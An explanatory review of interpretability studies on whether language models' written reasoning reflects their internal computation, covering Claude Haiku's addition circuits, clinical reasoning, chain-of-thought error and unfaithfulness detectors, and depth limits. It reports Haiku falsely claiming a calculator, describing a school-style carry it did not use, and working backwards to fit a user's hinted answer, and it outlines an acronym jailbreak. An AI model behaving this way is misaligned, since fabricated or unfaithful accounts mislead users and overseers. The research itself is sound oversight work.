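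Haiku computes 36+59 along an approximate path and an exact path at the same time. On the approximate path, features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates one for sums near 92. On the exact path, which deals only with last digits, features for numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

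The exact path needs a feature for this pair of digits because no feature can detect a sum in one step. Before the threshold, a feature's value is a contribution from one number plus a contribution from the other. If h(a, b) is that value for a + b, then

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

A feature that was active on both 1+4 and 2+3 would also be active on at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, neither of which makes 5. So the model first has to detect particular pairs of numbers, much as a person who has memorised the addition table does.

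Interventions support the split between the paths. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the rest of the exact path but left the "near 92" features mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate features did the opposite. When the researchers reversed the features for the pair 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over about five numbers, as if the model still had the rough size of the sum but not its last digit.

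The same pair feature is active in text that doesn't mention addition. To predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku seems to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

### Why adding and explaining come apart

The researchers also asked Haiku for the sum in conversation, then asked how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The graph for "95" in this conversation contained the same features as before. The model did combine 6 and 9, as it said, but the graph shows an approximate sum instead of a carried 1.

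Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which mostly describe the method people learn at school. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights to make the right digits more likely, whatever mechanism produced them. Neither process does much to make the model's explanation match its own mechanism.

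Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to do some of its addition outside the J-space, and if Haiku works similarly, it may be unable to report the approximate path.

Other written explanations match the traced computation much better. In one example, Haiku read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never named preeclampsia, but features representing it were active and promoted the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits the gallbladder and bile duct disorders it had also represented.

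A third explanation was harder to judge. Haiku suggested asking a patient who might have heart failure about chest pain, and explained the suggestion by listing several heart conditions that chest pain could indicate. Features for some of those conditions promoted the answer, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had weighed one diagnosis against another.

### Three chains of thought

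A chain of thought can help produce the answer because it comes first, unlike the explanations discussed so far, which came afterward. Lindsey and colleagues traced three chains of thought in Haiku.

In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that it got there through the square root of 64, so the written step reflected what the model had done. (It may well have memorised that root, but its answer did depend on the number in the question.)

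The other two problems required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. In one, it stated a value and claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the graph. They call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning the model made up an answer without regard for whether it was true.

In the remaining case, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The model would next multiply the cosine by 5. In the graph, features for 4 and for dividing by 5 led to 0.8, the value that would produce the user's answer. In its written reasoning, the model gave 0.8 as the cosine.

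With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so someone checking the step for accuracy could accept 0.8 as close enough and miss that the model had worked backwards.

To test the backward route, the researchers suppressed each group of features along it, which weakened the later groups. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8, and suppressing the later "say 8" features made answers beginning with 8 less likely.

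The researchers also changed the answer the user claimed to have found. On the cosine problem, the chain of thought consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested. On the square-root problem, Haiku always gave 8 as the root of 64 and reached the correct final answer, despite some second-guessing. This test requires only a change to the prompt, so anyone can run it on a closed model. It can show that a hint determines the answer, but the circuit trace is what shows how the model uses the hint.

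The case of the imaginary calculator is the least certain. Haiku may have guessed, or it may have done a calculation in parts of the model that the transcoder misses. Lindsey and colleagues also mention that the model may have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random number is likely to be close to 1 or −1. The backward reasoning has better support because the researchers found a mechanism and changed it. But their graphs hold attention fixed, so they can't show why the model used the hint at all.

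The researchers also chose artificial problems and had a good idea of what they would find. An auditor reading an ordinary chain of thought may not know which part of the prompt to vary or which step to suspect.

### Checking written steps from their graphs

A general check would have to work without such a guess. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, first posted in October 2025, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise wrong reasoning steps from their attribution graphs. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and replaced its MLPs with per-layer transcoders.

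For each written step, the researchers computed a graph and kept the parts responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. They then summarised the remaining graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely the features were connected. A classifier used these numbers to predict whether the step was correct.

The model solved randomly generated true-or-false expressions, arithmetic expressions, and school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. For the generated problems, the researchers kept a label only if a larger language model and a program agreed on it. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model and checked many of its labels by hand. They discarded everything after the first wrong step, because a later calculation can be correct in itself but use a wrong number.

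The table gives each method's AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect method scores 100. The baselines used the model's output probabilities or its activations.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best baseline | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79% |
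| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 62.6 | 80% |

The graphs contain information about errors, but the classifier would be a poor tool for detecting them in practice. Only 0.2% of the steps in the true-or-false data were wrong, so nearly all the steps it flagged there would be correct. It also transferred badly between tasks. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57.0 on GSM8K, below the best baseline, and after training on GSM8K, it did worse than guessing on true-or-false expressions. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance.

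The arithmetic score fell only from 92.5 to 90.9 without measures of the graph's shape, and to 88.3 without the statistics on how active and influential the features were.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the written steps were correct, not whether they were faithful to the model's computation. Haiku's 0.8 was nearly correct but unfaithful. A step can also be faithful but wrong, as when a model multiplies first where it should add first and writes that down.

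### Comparing the circuit with the text

Shen, Tan and colleagues tried to detect unfaithful chains of thought in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (May 2026). Their method represents a chain of thought in two ways and measures how much the two representations differ.

1. In each sentence, it selects a few important tokens. These are tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different choice would have changed the rest of the sentence or what followed.
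2. It traces a small circuit from those tokens, and a neural network turns the circuit into a vector.
3. It makes a second vector for the sentence by averaging the model's activations at layer 15 over all its tokens.
4. It links the sentences into two graphs, one for each kind of vector. A link is stronger if one sentence directly follows the other or if their vectors are similar.

To compare the graphs, the method matches the sentences of one with those of the other and adds up

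α · (difference in link strength)² + (1 − α) · (difference in vectors)²

Here α sets how much the links count. The lowest total over all possible matchings is the unfaithfulness score.

The team tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B's chains of thought from FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. The questions cover logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine.

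| Dataset | Accuracy of circuit comparison | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| LogicQA | 69.0% | 57.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 78.0% | 68.0% |
| AQuA | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| HLE-Bio | 78.0% | 70.2% |

On AQuA and HLE-Bio, the best alternative was a language model that judged the written text. The circuit comparison beat it by 3.3 points on AQuA by these figures, although the paper states 5.4. On F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, the circuit comparison led the best alternative by only 1.4 to 4.2 points. The accuracies for circuit-based methods are all whole percentages, while most of the others aren't, so the researchers may not have scored every method on the same examples.

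The labels are a bigger limitation of the result than the numbers. People assigned them from visible signs, such as reasoning that seems to justify an answer already chosen or steps that don't connect with the question, without an independent record of what happened inside the model. A detector that agrees with these labels has learned to predict human judgements of faithfulness, which may be wrong when a false account is as plausible as Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1.

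The training also produces part of the effect, because it pushes the two graphs together for chains labelled faithful and apart for those labelled unfaithful. A larger distance therefore isn't independent evidence of a mismatch. The "external" graph also comes from the model's activations while it processes the text, so both graphs are internal. A stronger test would use cases where an intervention had already established how the model reached its answer.

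Scoring used fewer computing resources than Zhao's method, which ran out of memory on LogicQA and HLE-Bio. Selecting tokens before tracing reduced the number traced by 62 to 69% and peak memory use by about half.

### What a fixed number of layers allows

These checks treat the written reasoning as a report on computation that happened elsewhere, but writing can also be part of the computation, because a single forward pass can perform only a limited number of successive steps.

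Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, each step needs the result of the one before, and each takes one block of the network. A model with 48 blocks can't finish it in one pass. A longer prompt doesn't raise the limit, because information still moves only from earlier layers to later ones.

A written token gets around this because it enters the next pass at the bottom layer. If a model has L blocks and writes T tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain grows from L steps to about

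(T + 1) · L

A token carries little information, at most about 16 bits with GPT-2's vocabulary, but later forward passes can also attend to the richer vectors computed in earlier ones.

The limit applies only to steps that depend on one another. Haiku's two paths for addition run in parallel, and a memorised fact can replace several steps. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps, but adding them in pairs takes three rounds. The number of steps a person would write down is therefore a poor guide to how many layers a model needs.

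A language model can easily carry out a short chain of reasoning internally. For example, Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27 without writing 9. Its features for 4+5 promote "9" as an output by default, but when the sum still has to be multiplied, they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result.

### What models solve with and without writing

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested the argument by having three models answer the same questions with and without a chain of thought. The results for one of them, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, were:

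| Benchmark | Without written reasoning | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 23.1% | 91.1% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 16.8% | 84.3% |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 74.1% | 78.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4% | 45.7% |

In all three models, written reasoning added 54 to 68 points on the two maths benchmarks and 0 to 4.6 points on the knowledge and science questions, contrary to the study's prediction that it would lower scores on those questions. On programming, it lowered one model's score by 28.7 points and raised the others' by 9.1 and 23.2.

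The depth argument predicts this pattern, but depth may not explain the whole gap. Models usually learn maths from worked solutions, so they have also seen fewer examples of immediate answers. Varying the number of steps within one kind of problem is a cleaner test of depth. *Think Fast* (June 2026) did this with questions that require following a series of links. It found that the best models could reliably follow five or six links without writing anything, which is more than the two needed for the Dallas question.

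The same study also repeated the question in the prompt, which adds token positions but no layers or new information. On causal reasoning, 50 repeats raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by about 20 points from a baseline of 23.7%, but lowered Opus 4.1's by 8.5 points. GPT-4o, an older model, generally did slightly worse with repeats. Some models can evidently use the extra positions for reasoning they don't write out, so a poor score without written reasoning doesn't always mean that the model has too few layers for the task.

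Written reasoning can also hurt performance. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) compared 95 models on 87 tasks with medical text in nine languages, and 82 of the models did worse with a chain of thought. The tasks included classifying documents and extracting information, which may involve little step-by-step work that writing could help with.

### Changing the written steps

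A model that scores better when it writes out its reasoning may not be using the content of the steps, because extra tokens might help regardless of what they contain. To test this, researchers have to change the steps and see whether the answer changes.

In one example from Zhao and colleagues, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote that 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early and ended with 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and the graph showed a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set this feature to zero at that point, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct.

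The later steps followed from the changed one, as expected if the model was calculating from what it had written. If the suppressed feature stayed at zero, it could have affected those steps directly, but the correct final step was itself a multiplication. This is only one repaired example, and the researchers describe it as a proof of concept.

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measures how likely a model is to reach the right answer from each point in a chain of thought. Some tokens, including some that look trivial, raise that chance sharply, while long stretches add nothing or lower it. Weaker models also did better when they continued from part of a stronger model's reasoning. Only text passes between the models, so the benefit must come from the words rather than the stronger model's internal state.

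Much of the text may still be unnecessary. Hu, Ward and colleagues (*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, 2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write long chains of thought. They trained small transcoders to reproduce how this training had changed the model's MLPs, and added them to the MLPs of the model as it was before the training. About 5,600 of the transcoders' features led to hesitation words such as "wait". Removing these features more than halved the length of responses without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the original reasoning model also shortened its responses, but slightly lowered accuracy.

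### When the words have to come first

A model can reason internally before it writes if the necessary steps fit within one pass through its layers and it connects the right information. Haiku, for example, represents Texas before it writes "Austin", and preeclampsia before it asks about the patient's vision. The model's reasoning depends on its written words when it needs more steps than fit in one pass, or when it fails to make a connection until it has written something down.

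A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, is an example of such a failure. The prompt told Haiku to spell out the word "bomb" from the initials of other words and then say how to make one. Haiku's features for requests about making a bomb were still inactive after it wrote the word. They became active only when it wrote "To make a bomb", at roughly 80% of their level on an openly harmful request. When Lindsey and colleagues activated one of these features earlier, on the spelled-out word, the model could refuse immediately, which shows that it already had the right concept and could act on it.

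Within one chain of thought, a model can compute a step before writing it and then use the written step in later computation. On the cosine problem with the hint, Haiku derived 0.8 from the user's answer before writing it. Once 0.8 was in the text, the model could start from it when multiplying by 5.
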